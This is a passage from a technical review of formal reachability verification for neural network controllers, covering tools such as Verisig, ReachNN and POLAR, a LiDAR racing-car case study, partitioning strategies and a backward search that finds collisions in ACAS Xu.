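They also verified a quadrotor that follows a planned path between obstacles. They divided its starting positions into 16 2.5 cm squares and proved for each that the quadrotor stays within 0.32 m of the path over 30 control steps. This took between 11 and 59 minutes per square. The network chooses one of eight fixed actions, and when a set of states allows more than one action, Verisig has to follow each separately. The number of cases can therefore grow exponentially with the number of steps.

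Verisig's running time for a single pass through the network grew linearly with the number of layers, up to the ten that Ivanov and colleagues tested. A competing method that approximated each sigmoid with about 100 straight pieces was faster on small networks, but its running time grew exponentially with depth.

### Sherlock and ReachNN fit polynomials

Another approach treats the whole network as one function and replaces it with a polynomial. Sherlock, a tool by Souradeep Dutta and colleagues, originally computed the exact output interval of a ReLU network. Its 2019 successor samples the network's inputs and fits a polynomial in the state variables, possibly in several pieces, to the outputs. It then bounds the largest difference between the polynomial and the network. Using more pieces or a higher degree reduces this difference. The method works only for ReLU networks, as Huang and colleagues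 point out.

Their own tool, ReachNN, accepts any network with a Lipschitz constant, including one that mixes ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. It uses Bernstein polynomials. For a function κ of one input between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

B(x) = sum over k = 0, …, d of κ(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ · (1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of d. The factors that multiply the values κ(k/d) are never negative and always add up to 1, so B(x) is a weighted average of samples of κ. With m inputs, the samples form a grid and each input contributes its own factor. Other boxes only need rescaling.

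The small network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x| illustrates the approximation error. On [−1, 1], the degree-2 polynomial uses the network's values at x = −1, 0 and 1, which are 1, 0 and 1, and gives (1 + x²)/2. It is exact at both ends, and its largest error is 0.5, at x = 0. Degree 4 reduces the largest error to 0.375.

A proof needs a guaranteed bound on this error. One bound is available before the tool evaluates the polynomial anywhere:

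error ≤ (L/2) · √(1/d₁ + … + 1/dₘ) · w

where L is the network's Lipschitz constant, dⱼ the degree in input j, and w the longest side of the box. For |x| with degree 2, L = 1 and w = 2, so the bound is 0.71. Halving it requires either four times the degree or a box half as wide.

ReachNN gets a tighter bound from samples. It cuts the box into small cells and computes the difference between network and polynomial at the centre of each. Between the centre and any other point of the cell, the network can change by at most L times half the cell's diagonal. The same limit holds for the polynomial, because a Bernstein polynomial never has a larger Lipschitz constant than the function it approximates. Therefore

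error ≤ largest difference at any centre + L · (diagonal of a cell).

For |x| with 100 cells, this gives 0.49 + 0.02 = 0.51, close to the true 0.5.

The number of cells rises steeply with the number of inputs. Suppose L is 10, each side of the box is 0.1 long, and the second term must not exceed 0.01. Two inputs then need about 20,000 cells, four need 1.6 billion, and five, as in the left-turn planner, need more than 500 billion. The polynomial grows too, and with degree 3 in each of five inputs it has 1,024 terms.

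A large Lipschitz constant has a similar effect. ReachNN computes this constant by multiplying a bound for each layer, so the result can be far above the true value. For one network that balances a pendulum on a cart, the computed constant was 874.5, and the reachable set became useless by the tenth step. Huang and colleagues trained a replacement network to imitate the original while penalising large weights. The replacement had a constant of at most 14.7, and its reachable set was much tighter. The analysis applies only to the replacement, so the vehicle has to use that network.

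The ReachNN paper compares ReachNN with Sherlock and Verisig on six systems with two to four state variables, each with four different networks. The task was to prove that every trajectory ends in a target set. The table shows for how many of the six systems each tool proved this.

| Activation | Sherlock | Verisig | ReachNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6 | not applicable | 6 |
| Sigmoid | not applicable | 3 | 4 |
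| Tanh | not applicable | 3 | 2 |
| Mixed | not applicable | not applicable | 4 |

ReachNN's advantage was its generality. On the sigmoid and tanh networks, ReachNN and Verisig each proved six of the twelve cases, though not the same six. ReachNN was much slower than Sherlock on the ReLU networks, taking between two minutes and more than two hours, compared with 3 to 139 seconds for Sherlock.

### POLAR passes Taylor models through the layers

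ReachNN needs so many samples because it treats the network as a black-box function of all its inputs. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) goes through the network one layer at a time, where each activation function has a single input, and encloses the values in each layer with Taylor models. A Taylor model of a function f over a box is a polynomial p and an error interval I such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in the box.

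To add two Taylor models, POLAR adds their polynomials and their error intervals. To multiply them, it multiplies the polynomials and includes all the other terms in the error interval. For example, if x lies in 0.5x₀ + [−0.01, 0.01] and x₀ is between −1 and 1, then x² lies in 0.25x₀² + [−0.0101, 0.0101]. POLAR also moves terms above a chosen degree into the error interval, which keeps the polynomials from growing without limit.

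One control step then goes as follows:

1. Start with Taylor models that give the current state as a function of the starting state x₀.
2. Multiply them by the layer's weights and add its constants. This gives a Taylor model, and from it an interval [a, b], for each neuron's input.
3. Enclose each activation function on [a, b] with a polynomial in one variable plus an error interval.
4. Insert the neuron's Taylor model into that polynomial.
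5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every layer. The final result gives the control input u as a function of x₀.
6. Enclose the vehicle's motion with x and u both written in terms of x₀, so that the connection between them survives.

Verisig 2.0, also from 2021, passes Taylor models through the layers in a similar way, but it obtains the polynomial in step 3 from the activation function's derivatives, so it cannot handle ReLUs. POLAR can also use a Bernstein polynomial, which requires no derivatives. For smooth activations, POLAR computes both polynomials and keeps the one that leaves the smaller error after step 4.

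The ReLU case has a simple exact error bound, which Huang and colleagues first used in 2022. The ReLU's graph bends upward, so its Bernstein polynomial p never lies below it, and the gap is largest at zero, where it equals p(0). On [−1, 1] with degree 2, p(x) = (x + 1)²/4 and p(0) = 0.25. Moving the polynomial down by half the gap gives

ReLU(x) lies in (x + 1)²/4 − 0.125 + [−0.125, 0.125].

The straight upper line used in linear bound propagation has a gap of 0.5 at the same point.

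Error intervals also grow from layer to layer because each is stored as an upright box, even when the weights rotate it. Suppose one layer rotates the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] by 45 degrees and the next rotates it back. Wrapping the result in an upright box after each layer doubles the square's sides, although the two rotations cancel. POLAR avoids this wrapping error by storing the error interval together with the matrix that acts on it. It multiplies the matrices of successive layers and computes a box only at the end. For activation functions, it includes the linear part of the polynomial in this product and treats the rest as new error. The extra work grows with the square of the number of layers.

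The hardest test was a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a network with three layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. Six of the variables started anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and the quadrotor had to reach a target altitude. POLAR followed it for 50 control steps in 21 minutes and proved that it reached the target. Verisig 2.0 took more than five hours for three steps, and in the fourth its error interval on the network's output grew to about 10¹⁵. With starting intervals a quarter as wide and polynomials of degree 3, storing the matrices reduced the final error in altitude by a factor of about eight. With the full intervals, only the complete method with degree 4 completed all 50 steps.

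POLAR settled all 28 test cases and was on average eight times faster than the next best tool. It took about five minutes on a cruise-control system with six state variables and a tanh network, compared with 84 minutes for Verisig 2.0. Huang and colleagues ran the competing tools themselves. They could not prove any of the cases with NNV, which bounds the network with star sets and bounds the vehicle separately. They suspect this is because NNV was built for linear systems, so the result may reflect its intended use as much as its method.

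POLAR's running time depends more on the size of the starting set than on the size of the network. For the quadrotor, it rose from 270 to 1,271 seconds when the starting intervals became eight times as wide. Functional enclosures therefore reduce but do not eliminate the need to split the starting set.

### A racing car with a laser scanner

The test systems so far gave the network exact positions and speeds. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tried a more realistic input, only the distances that a LiDAR sensor measures with laser rays. The network maps these distances directly to a steering angle between −15 and 15 degrees to drive an F1/10 car, a small model racing car, through hallways with right-angle turns.

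The vehicle model has four state variables: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. The throttle is constant, which limits the speed to about 2.4 m/s, and the model ignores sideways slip. The sensor model computes each ray's length from the car's position and heading. If the wall that the ray hits is at distance d, and the ray makes an angle α with the shortest line to that wall, the measured distance is

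d / cos(α).

This model is difficult to verify for two reasons. A ray near a corner may hit either of two walls, and when the set of possible states allows both, the tool has to follow both cases. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays. The readings from rays almost parallel to a wall are also very sensitive to the car's heading. At 1 m from the wall, turning a ray from 0 to 1 degree off the perpendicular changes its reading by 0.15 mm, but turning it from 75 to 76 degrees changes the reading by 27 cm.

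Ivanov and colleagues trained 16 networks with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, which improve a controller by trial and error. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 or 128 tanh neurons. Twelve networks used 21 of the 1,081 rays in a full scan, two used 41 and two used 61. The reward penalised large steering angles on straight stretches, partly because smooth steering is easier to verify.

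The property to verify was that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall for 7 seconds, long enough to complete one turn. The car could start anywhere in a 20 cm range across the hallway. Ivanov and colleagues divided this range into 40 intervals of 0.5 cm and ran Verisig on each. If the error was too large, they tried intervals of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm.

| Algorithm | Rays | Neurons per layer | Networks verified | Interval |
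|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 21 | 64 | 2 of 3 | 0.2 cm |
| DDPG | 21 | 128 | 0 of 3 | none |
| TD3 | 21 | 64 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 cm |
| TD3 | 21 | 128 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 cm |
| TD3 | 41 | 64 | incomplete | 0.2 cm |
| TD3 | 41 | 128 | 0 of 1 | none |
| TD3 | 61 | 64 and 128 | 0 of 2 | none |

For the verified networks, a single interval took between one and two and a half hours on average. A full proof therefore needed at least 40 hours of computing, though the intervals could run in parallel on an 80-core machine. About a tenth of the time went into the network and most of the rest into the sensor and vehicle models. For the network with 41 rays, 2 of the 100 intervals had not finished after 24 hours, so the union of the finished intervals leaves 4 mm of starting positions without a proof. The paper still describes this network as the largest that Verisig could handle.

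Network size was a poor predictor of how hard a network was to verify. Two TD3 networks with 128 neurons per layer passed verification with the coarsest intervals, while a DDPG network with 64 neurons per layer failed even with the finest. In simulation, small changes in starting position made the hard-to-verify networks steer very differently.

Ivanov and colleagues then covered most of the reflective surfaces in the hallway, because the sensor registers a reflected ray as open space, and drove the real car ten times with each of the twelve 21-ray networks. The car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs. The seven verified networks were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the other five in 45 of 50 (90%). These rates are nearly the same, although the paper describes the verification result as strongly correlated with safe behaviour.

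With the reflective surfaces uncovered, the six TD3 networks were still safe in 54 of 60 runs, but the six DDPG networks were safe in only 22 of 60. Of the two verified DDPG networks, one was safe in none of its 10 runs and the other in 2. Their proofs still hold for the sensor model, which has no missing rays. When Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays near the turn in simulation, the DDPG network with no safe runs on the real car stayed safe in only 24% of simulated runs. They could not train a network that coped with such faults. The need for very small intervals had been a warning that the network reacted strongly to small changes in its input.

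### The first competitions, 2019 and 2020

The yearly competition between verification tools first included neural network controllers in 2019. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (2019) lists five benchmark problems and three participating tools: NNV, Sherlock and Verisig. For the following year, Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report*, list seven problems and four tools: NNV, OVERT, VenMAS and ReachNN*, a version of ReachNN that computes its error bounds on a graphics processor. Neither report ranks the tools. In 2020 each team ran its own tool on its own computer, so the running times are hard to compare.

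The 2020 problems show how small a system had to be for the tools to verify it. In the cruise-control problem, the car ahead starts between 79 and 100 m away and suddenly brakes, and the tools had to prove that the controlled car keeps a safe distance for the next 5 seconds. The network has five layers of 20 neurons. In another problem, the tools had to check whether a car with four state variables reaches a parking-sized target within 10 seconds. The network has 500 neurons in one layer, but the car's starting position varies by only 0.05 in each direction.

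The tools also accepted different kinds of models. OVERT and VenMAS both needed ReLU networks. OVERT also needed a vehicle model that moves in discrete time steps, while VenMAS needed a piecewise linear model of the network's environment. NNV and ReachNN* could handle continuous-time motion and activations other than ReLU.

The organisers had to adapt one benchmark to these limits. In it, a network advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot may respond with any of several accelerations. For tools that could not track every response efficiently, the organisers proposed fixing one acceleration at each step, either the middle one or the one that brings the two aircraft closest together. A proof that assumes the middle acceleration does not cover a pilot who responds more weakly.

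## Where to split, when to split again and how to join the pieces, 2020–2023

Ivanov and colleagues found by trial and error how finely to divide the starting positions in the racing-car and Mountain Car proofs. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups developed rules that choose the pieces automatically. How well a rule works depends partly on how the verifier joins the pieces afterwards.

### Two uses of union

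A verifier can cut the current set of states into cells and enclose the states that each cell can lead to in one control step. The union of these enclosures is the set for the next step. If the bound on one cell is very loose, the union includes extra states that the verifier must follow through every later step. If any of them reaches the unsafe set, the proof fails for every starting state, including those whose trajectories never came near that cell.

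A verifier can also follow each starting cell separately up to the horizon and collect the cells that it proves safe. The union of these cells is a certified region, and a car that starts anywhere inside it is safe. A failed cell only leaves a gap in the region, as one of the 13 intervals did in Mountain Car. The engineer can split the failed cell further, retrain the network or rule out starting there.

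The effect of a failed cell can also lie between these two cases. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, train networks that steer a robot among obstacles. They cover the robot's safe states with cells and compute each cell's successor set, which contains the states the robot can reach from that cell in one step. If every successor set stays within the safe states, the robot is safe for ever, because the same argument applies at every step. If a cell fails, the overlap between its successor set and the unsafe states limits how large the violation can be. Vlantis and colleagues penalise this overlap during training and split or merge cells according to its size, so cells far from any obstacle stay large. A failed cell can also affect robots that start in other cells, because they may enter it later.

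### Splitting once or at every step

The lane-keeping example shows how much the timing of the cuts matters. There, x′ = x + u with u = −0.5x, and separate bounds made the computed interval grow by a factor of 1.5 per step. Suppose that the verifier cuts the starting interval [−1, 1] into 20 cells of width w = 0.1. A cell with centre c and half-width h leads to

x′ in 0.5c ± 1.5h.

The centre moves toward zero as it should, and only the width is wrong. If the verifier never splits the cells again, each has a half-width of 0.05 · 1.5¹⁰, or about 2.9, after ten steps. This is much smaller than the 58 reached without splitting, but the union is still wider than the starting interval.

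Now suppose that the verifier joins the cells after every step into one interval [−b, b] and cuts it into new cells of width w. The outermost cell has its centre at b − 0.5w and a half-width of 0.5w. Its upper end determines the new half-width of the union:

b′ = 0.5(b − 0.5w) + 1.5 · 0.5w = 0.5b + 0.5w.

This sequence settles at b = w, because 0.5w + 0.5w = w.

| Steps | True half-width | Split once | Split at every step |
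|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 2.9 | 0.10 |

Splitting again at every step even takes less computation here, because the set shrinks and soon needs only three cells. The verifier bounds 62 cells over the ten steps, compared with 200 if it follows the original 20 throughout. A set that grew would need more cells each time. The number of cells in a grid also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which matters more when the verifier has to bound a whole grid at every step.

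Joining also discards the record of which starting states led where. If the union touches the unsafe set at step eight, the verifier cannot prove any of the starting cells safe. Following each starting cell separately keeps this record. A verifier can combine the two methods by following each cell separately and splitting and joining only the pieces that came from the same cell, but the amounts of work then multiply.

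### Lists, boxes and contained sets

In one dimension, overlapping intervals join into a single interval without adding any states. With two or more variables, the verifier can store the union as a list of sets or as a single shape, which may add states. For two unit squares that touch at a corner, [0, 1] × [0, 1] and [1, 2] × [1, 2], the list has an area of 2. Their convex hull, the smallest set without dents that contains both, has an area of 3, and the smallest upright box has an area of 4. A car's successor sets often lie along a diagonal like this because a faster car is also farther along the road.

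Keeping the boxes in a list adds no states, but if the verifier cuts every box into four at each step and never joins any, one box becomes more than a million after ten steps. Replacing the boxes with a single enclosing box avoids this growth but adds area that none of them covered.

A verifier can also drop a set that lies entirely inside another set it has already followed. This adds no states and loses no trajectories, because every trajectory from the smaller set also starts in the larger one. It saves work only if such containment occurs, which is most likely when the vehicle returns to similar states, as on a race track.

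Joining pieces can even tighten a bound when the verifier computes probabilities. In *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study a robot with random disturbances. For each pair of cells, they compute an upper bound on the probability of moving from one to the other in a single step. The bound for the worst state in a cell applies to every state in that cell, so large cells give loose results.

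Suppose that some states in cell A move to cell B with probability as high as 0.9, and other states in A move to cell C with probability as high as 0.9. If the robot later collides with probability at most 0.5 from either B or C, adding the two routes bounds the collision probability at 0.9 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.9. But if B and C are far apart, no single state can be likely to reach both. If each state in A has a probability above 0.05 of reaching at most one of them, its probability of reaching either is at most 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. Sun and colleagues therefore merge B and C as targets from A, which lowers the bound to 0.95 · 0.5 = 0.475.

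### Letting simulations choose the cell

ReluVal chose where to cut by asking whether a cell's bound proved a given property. A closed-loop verifier often has no such property for the network alone and simply needs a tight set of outputs. An earlier method by Xiang and colleagues used simulations to find the cells worth cutting. Everett, Habibi and How (2020), in *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning*, changed the order in which it cuts them:

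1. Run the network on random inputs and draw a box around the outputs.
2. Bound the network's outputs over the whole input set and put this set on a list as the first cell.
3. Take the cell whose output bound extends farthest beyond the sampled box.
4. If the bound lies inside the sampled box, stop cutting that cell. Otherwise, cut it in half, bound both halves and put them back on the list.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to a limit on time or on the number of bounds, then take the union of all the bounds.

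The older method split the cell it had added last, even if that cell did not affect the outer edge of the result. Both versions can leave many cells large. For f(x) = |x|, for example, the middle of the three cells can stay large because its loose bound does not affect the union.

The samples only affect which cells the program cuts. A poor sample makes the result looser but still sound, because the union includes a guaranteed bound for every cell. Step 5 needs a limit because random samples rarely hit the network's true extremes, so the bounds for cells that contain those extremes usually extend slightly beyond the sampled box.

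Everett and colleagues also tried a version that first grows one large cell around an input whose output lies in the middle of the samples. It enlarges this cell as long as the bound stays inside the sampled box, then splits only the remaining inputs. On a random network with two inputs and 50 hidden ReLUs, both versions used about 280 cells in two seconds and overestimated the true output set's area by 1.8%. This error was 95% smaller than that of the older method, which used plain intervals.

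Part of that gain came from better bounds on each cell. In a test with a robot arm, a small network predicted the position of the hand from two joint angles. The new cutting rule alone reduced the error by 80%, and combining it with CROWN, a form of linear bound propagation, reduced it by 96%.

The table shows a further test, which separates the two effects. It lists the error of the enclosing box after at most 100 bounds, averaged over ten random networks of each kind. All three columns use CROWN, and an error of 0 would mean the box is exact.

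| Network | No cuts | Older rule | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, one hidden layer | 3.3 | 0.012 | 0.053 |
| Two inputs, many hidden layers | 242,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Four inputs, one hidden layer | 4 billion | 817 | 552 |

Splitting the inputs helped greatly in every case, much more than the choice between the two rules did. On the smallest networks, the older rule was four times more accurate than the newer one. With four uncertain inputs, 100 bounds were far too few for either rule, and Everett and colleagues leave inputs with more uncertain dimensions to future work.

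Tighter bounds can also change how a robot behaves. In one simulated encounter, a network scored 11 possible actions for a robot that knew another robot's position only to within 0.5 m. The robot chose the action with the best worst-case score. With CROWN's bounds on the unsplit input set, it took a cautious detour and reached its goal in 9 seconds. The greedy rule reduced this to 7 seconds, and the robot still avoided the other one.

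### From one network to a feedback loop

In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea to the closed loop. Their vehicle model is linear and moves in discrete steps, x′ = Ax + Bu, with bounded noise in the motion and the measurements. For each cell, CROWN provides two linear functions of the state that bound the control input u from above and below. The program substitutes these functions into the vehicle model before it computes numerical bounds on the next state. To bound a state variable from above, it uses the upper function where the coefficient in B is positive and the lower function where it is negative.

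The result is again a linear function of x. In the lane-keeping example, both linear functions would be −0.5x, so the program would get x′ = 0.5x exactly. This avoids the error that separate bounds introduce within each step, but storing the successors as a box still loses their connection to earlier steps.

The same paper shows how to include actuator limits, which matter for any planner that outputs an acceleration. If a is the network's output, the expression

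a_max − ReLU(a_max − a_min − ReLU(a − a_min))

equals a between the two limits, a_min below them and a_max above them. The verifier can therefore add the limits to the network as extra layers. This is exact for a single state, but over a whole cell the two new ReLUs need linear bounds too, which can add some error.

To tighten the reachable sets, the program cuts the starting set into cells, follows each cell through all time steps, and takes the union of the cells' reachable sets at every step. The cells can form a uniform grid, or the program can choose them with the greedy rule. To apply this rule, it simulates trajectories from random starting states and compares each cell's reachable sets with the boxes around these samples. Each cut takes a lot of computation because the program has to repeat the calculation through all time steps for both halves.

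Everett and colleagues report sets with five times less excess in 150 times less computing time than an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, a more demanding kind of optimisation. For a single cell, their linear bounds are looser than the earlier method's, but they are so much faster to compute that the program can use part of the saved time to process more cells. As with ReluVal, adding cells makes up for the looser bounds only if few variables are uncertain. Their experiments also include a system with 270 state variables, far too many to cut every axis.

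### Splitting when a box begins to grow

Both of these methods cut only the starting set, and the lane-keeping example showed how the error can return later. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, add cuts along the way, at the times and places where boxes grow fastest. Their tool, ReachMM-CG, follows each box by computing how its lower and upper corners move. At every control step, it treats each box as follows:

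1. Follow the box for a fraction γ of the control step and divide its new width by its old width to get a ratio C.
2. Estimate the width at the end of the step as C^(1/γ) times the old width.
3. If the estimate exceeds a chosen limit, go back to the start of the step, cut the box in half along all n axes and repeat with the 2ⁿ smaller boxes.
4. Otherwise, follow the box to the end of the step.

Suppose γ is 0.1 and a box grows by 3% in the first tenth of a step. The tool estimates that the box will grow by a factor of 1.03¹⁰, or about 34%, over the whole step. If the box was 0.17 wide, its estimated width is 0.23, which exceeds a limit of 0.2, so the tool cuts it. A bad estimate can make the analysis slower or less precise, but the proof remains sound because the tool encloses the full motion of every box it keeps.

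Bounding the network usually takes most of the computing time, so the tool does not do it for every new box. The linear functions that CROWN computes for a large box are also valid for the smaller boxes inside it, so the tool can evaluate them on each small box and get a narrower range of control inputs without running CROWN again. The user sets one limit on how many times the tool may cut a box and another on how many levels of cutting get their own network bounds. With four state variables, two levels of cutting and network bounds on only the first level, there can be 256 boxes but at most 16 runs of CROWN per control step.

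After each step, the tool also computes the tightest box around the smaller boxes that came from the same larger one. It uses this enclosing box to compute the next network bound, but continues to follow the smaller boxes individually. Any extra states in the enclosing box can loosen the network bound, but the tool does not follow them.

Harapanahalli and colleagues prove a limit on the error at time t:

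error ≤ e^(ct) · E₀ + ((e^(ct) − 1)/c) · (ℓ₁ · E₁ + ℓ₂ · E₂)

Here E₀ is the error from the size of the starting box, E₁ the largest error in the network bounds, and E₂ the error from disturbances. The factors ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ measure how strongly the vehicle model reacts to control inputs and disturbances. The rate at which the computed boxes grow is c, and they shrink if c is negative. Smaller boxes reduce E₀ and new network bounds reduce E₁, while cuts help most where c is large. The theorem assumes that the network updates the control input continuously, but in the vehicle experiment it does so every 0.25 seconds.

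That experiment uses a car model with two position variables, heading and speed. The network has two layers of 100 ReLUs and imitates a conventional controller that avoids a round obstacle. The car starts in a square with sides of 0.2, and the analysis covers 1.25 seconds of driving. With network bounds on both levels of cutting, a fixed grid took 4.3 seconds to compute a final box with a volume of 0.80. The adaptive method took 3.3 seconds for a volume of 0.79. With a looser width limit it took 2.6 seconds, but the volume rose to 0.99. Adding the second level of network bounds improved precision more than the choice of grid did, reducing the volume by about half or more in every configuration.

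The advantage was clearer on a system with only a position and a velocity, followed for five steps. The table gives the computing time and the area of the final set for a quick and a more precise setting of each tool. ReachLP is the linear-bound method of Everett and colleagues, and ReachLipBnB is a branch-and-bound method that uses Lipschitz constants.

| Method | Quick setting | Precise setting |
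|---|---|---|
| ReachMM-CG, adaptive cuts | 0.08 s, 0.10 | 0.83 s, 0.0075 |
| ReachMM, uniform grid | 0.26 s, 0.15 | 1.47 s, 0.0090 |
| ReachLP, uniform grid | 0.21 s, 0.15 | 3.15 s, 0.010 |
| ReachLP, greedy rule | 0.91 s, 0.53 | 2.16 s, 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | 0.96 s, 0.54 | 3.68 s, 0.012 |

The paper claims a 33% improvement in accuracy in a quarter of the time, which matches the results for the precise settings of ReachMM-CG and ReachLP's uniform grid. ReachMM-CG's area is 25% smaller than ReachLP's, which means ReachLP's is 33% larger.

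The greedy rule did worse here than a plain grid of 16 cells, although it used 205 runs. This is probably because the rule stops cutting a cell once that cell's sets lie inside the sampled boxes. The comparison measures the area of the union, so loose bounds inside those boxes still add to it. The greedy rule is therefore better suited to finding one tight outer box than to describing the exact shape of the reachable set.

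### Proving a racing planner safe for every lap

Splitting also helps with planners that contain no neural network. Karimi, Goyal and Duggirala (2021), in *Safety and progress proofs for a reactive planner and controller*, study a small racing car that has no map. At each moment, a conventional planner uses the current LiDAR scan to compute a Voronoi diagram, which consists of lines that are equally far from the nearest walls. The planner picks a point on this diagram at a fixed distance ℓ ahead, and a simple formula steers the car toward it:

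tan(steering angle) = 2L · g / ℓ²

where L is the distance between the axles and g is how far the point lies to the side of the car.

Their proof first removes the sensor from the problem. A scan shows only the visible walls, so the diagram that the car computes might differ from the diagram of the whole track. Karimi and colleagues prove that the two agree near the car if

R > M, R > L + ℓ + M/2 and D² ≥ (L + ℓ)² − m²/4.

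R is the sensor's range, m and M are the smallest and largest widths of the track, and D is the sensor's smallest distance from any wall. For example, if L = 0.3 m, ℓ = 1 m and the track is between 2 and 3 m wide, the sensor needs a range of more than 3 m and must stay at least 0.83 m from the walls. Where the track is narrowest, the sensor can move only 17 cm to either side of the centre line.

Under these conditions the chosen point depends only on the car's position and heading, and the verifier does not need to model individual laser rays, which Ivanov and colleagues had to do. The model has one mode for each straight segment of the diagram. Karimi and colleagues replace the exact condition for switching between segments, an arc of a circle, with a larger region that has straight edges. The model can therefore switch at more states than the planner, so a proof for the model also covers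 the planner.

CORA computed the reachable set until it repeated itself. If the set on some segment in the second lap lies inside the set on the same segment in the first lap, later laps cannot add new states. The car is then safe for an unlimited number of laps and completes each one. On the first track, CORA proved this in the second lap for starting positions within 0.3 of the reference point along each axis and headings within 0.2 radians. It succeeded on all five tracks, taking about a minute for each.

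With a larger starting set, in which both coordinates ranged from −0.8 to 0.6, CORA failed to compute a reachable set. Karimi and colleagues' program then cut the starting positions until it found a cell whose reachable set repeated itself. This cell extended 0.2 to each side of the reference point. The program also cut the rest of the starting set into cells, but it had to follow each of them only until its reachable set lay inside the set already computed for the first cell. It proved the whole starting set safe, although the starting positions covered more than five times the area of the original square.

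On tracks with turns of more than 90 degrees, CORA's reachable sets were too large for a proof even from small starting sets. Smaller cells reduce the error from the size of the starting set, but not error that builds up during the turn.

### Searching backward from a collision

All the methods so far follow the vehicle forward in time. If the unsafe set is much smaller than the set of possible starting states, it can be more efficient to start from the unsafe set and work backward to the states that lead to it. This is difficult with a neural network because the verifier cannot run it in reverse. A ReLU, for example, turns every negative input into 0, so the verifier can't recover the input from an output of 0.

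*Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) first finds all states from which any permitted control input could reach the target in one step. It then cuts this set into cells, bounds the network's output on each cell, and keeps only the states from which a control input within those bounds reaches the target. The result can include extra states from which the network would not actually reach the target, and these accumulate over backward steps as they do in forward analysis. In an experiment in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), a second pass cut the sets again and added constraints connecting several time steps. This reduced the final error from 21.96 to 2.74 but increased the running time from 1.3 to 3.4 seconds.

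Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched backward through the complete ACAS Xu system to settle whether an aircraft that follows its advice avoids a collision, a question Katz and colleagues had left open. Bak and Tran assumed favourable conditions, in which the intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the advised aircraft follows each new piece of advice immediately. A collision means that the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart, which the analysis checks once per second, when the networks update their advice.

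Bak and Tran avoid bounding the networks by changing the system slightly, so that it rounds the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before passing them to the networks. All states in a grid cell then receive the same advice, and running the network once per cell gives that advice exactly. This works for a network of any size or type, because the verifier only has to run it.

The search begins with a partition of all unsafe states. At the coarsest setting there are 4 cells for relative position, 11 for the aircraft's own speed, 12 for the intruder's speed and 240 for heading. Each combination occurs with five possible previous advisories and with the intruder either at a constant altitude difference or approaching vertically. This makes 4 · 11 · 12 · 240 · 5 · 2 = 1,267,200 cases. For each one, the program does the following:

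1. Assume that the aircraft followed a particular advisory during the last second and compute exactly where both aircraft were one second earlier.
2. Find all grid cells that this earlier set touches.
3. Run the networks on those cells and discard every cell where they would have given different advice.
4. Report a possible collision if any remaining cell lies more than 60,760 feet from the intruder, outside the system's range.
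5. Otherwise, go back another second from the remaining cells. If none remain, the case is safe.

Bak and Tran chose variables in which the motion between advisories is linear, so computing the states one second earlier adds no extra states. They split a set only where the networks give different advice, and they never enclose the pieces in a larger box. However, the initial cells for the unsafe states extend slightly beyond the true set, because their straight edges have to enclose a curved range of velocities.

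The program usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, a slow aircraft begins to turn as soon as the intruder comes within range but can't get out of the way in time. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turn it back into that path.

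The program proved the rounded system safe when the aircraft's own speed was restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 3.7 million cases and about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. It would not apply to an aircraft that uses the original networks without rounding. The rounded system was unsafe between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. After repeatedly refining the grid, Bak and Tran found a case at 964 feet per second in which the original networks led to a collision.

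Random simulation found far fewer of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude, and the batches averaged about 17 collisions each. With changing altitude, the average was 0.07. The fastest aircraft to collide in any simulation with changing altitude was flying at 343 feet per second, so 150 million simulations missed the collision at 964 feet per second.

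The backward search was also faster than an earlier forward analysis of a similar but simpler system, which fixed both speeds and took 227 processor hours for 74 million cells. For the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved all 38,400 of their cases safe in 61 seconds. On 128 virtual processors, that is at most about 2.2 processor hours, roughly a hundredth of the earlier time. However, the forward method can also account for sensor errors, inexact turns and delayed pilot responses, which Bak and Tran assume do not occur.

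## A planner divided into behaviours and an algorithm to verify it, 2022

Smaller cells tighten the bounds on a planner, but they cannot make an unsafe planner safe. Liu and colleagues argue that most single-network planners are unsafe if the car must sometimes go first and sometimes let another car pass. They propose a planner with a separate network for each behaviour and another that chooses between them, and verify this planner by partition and union.

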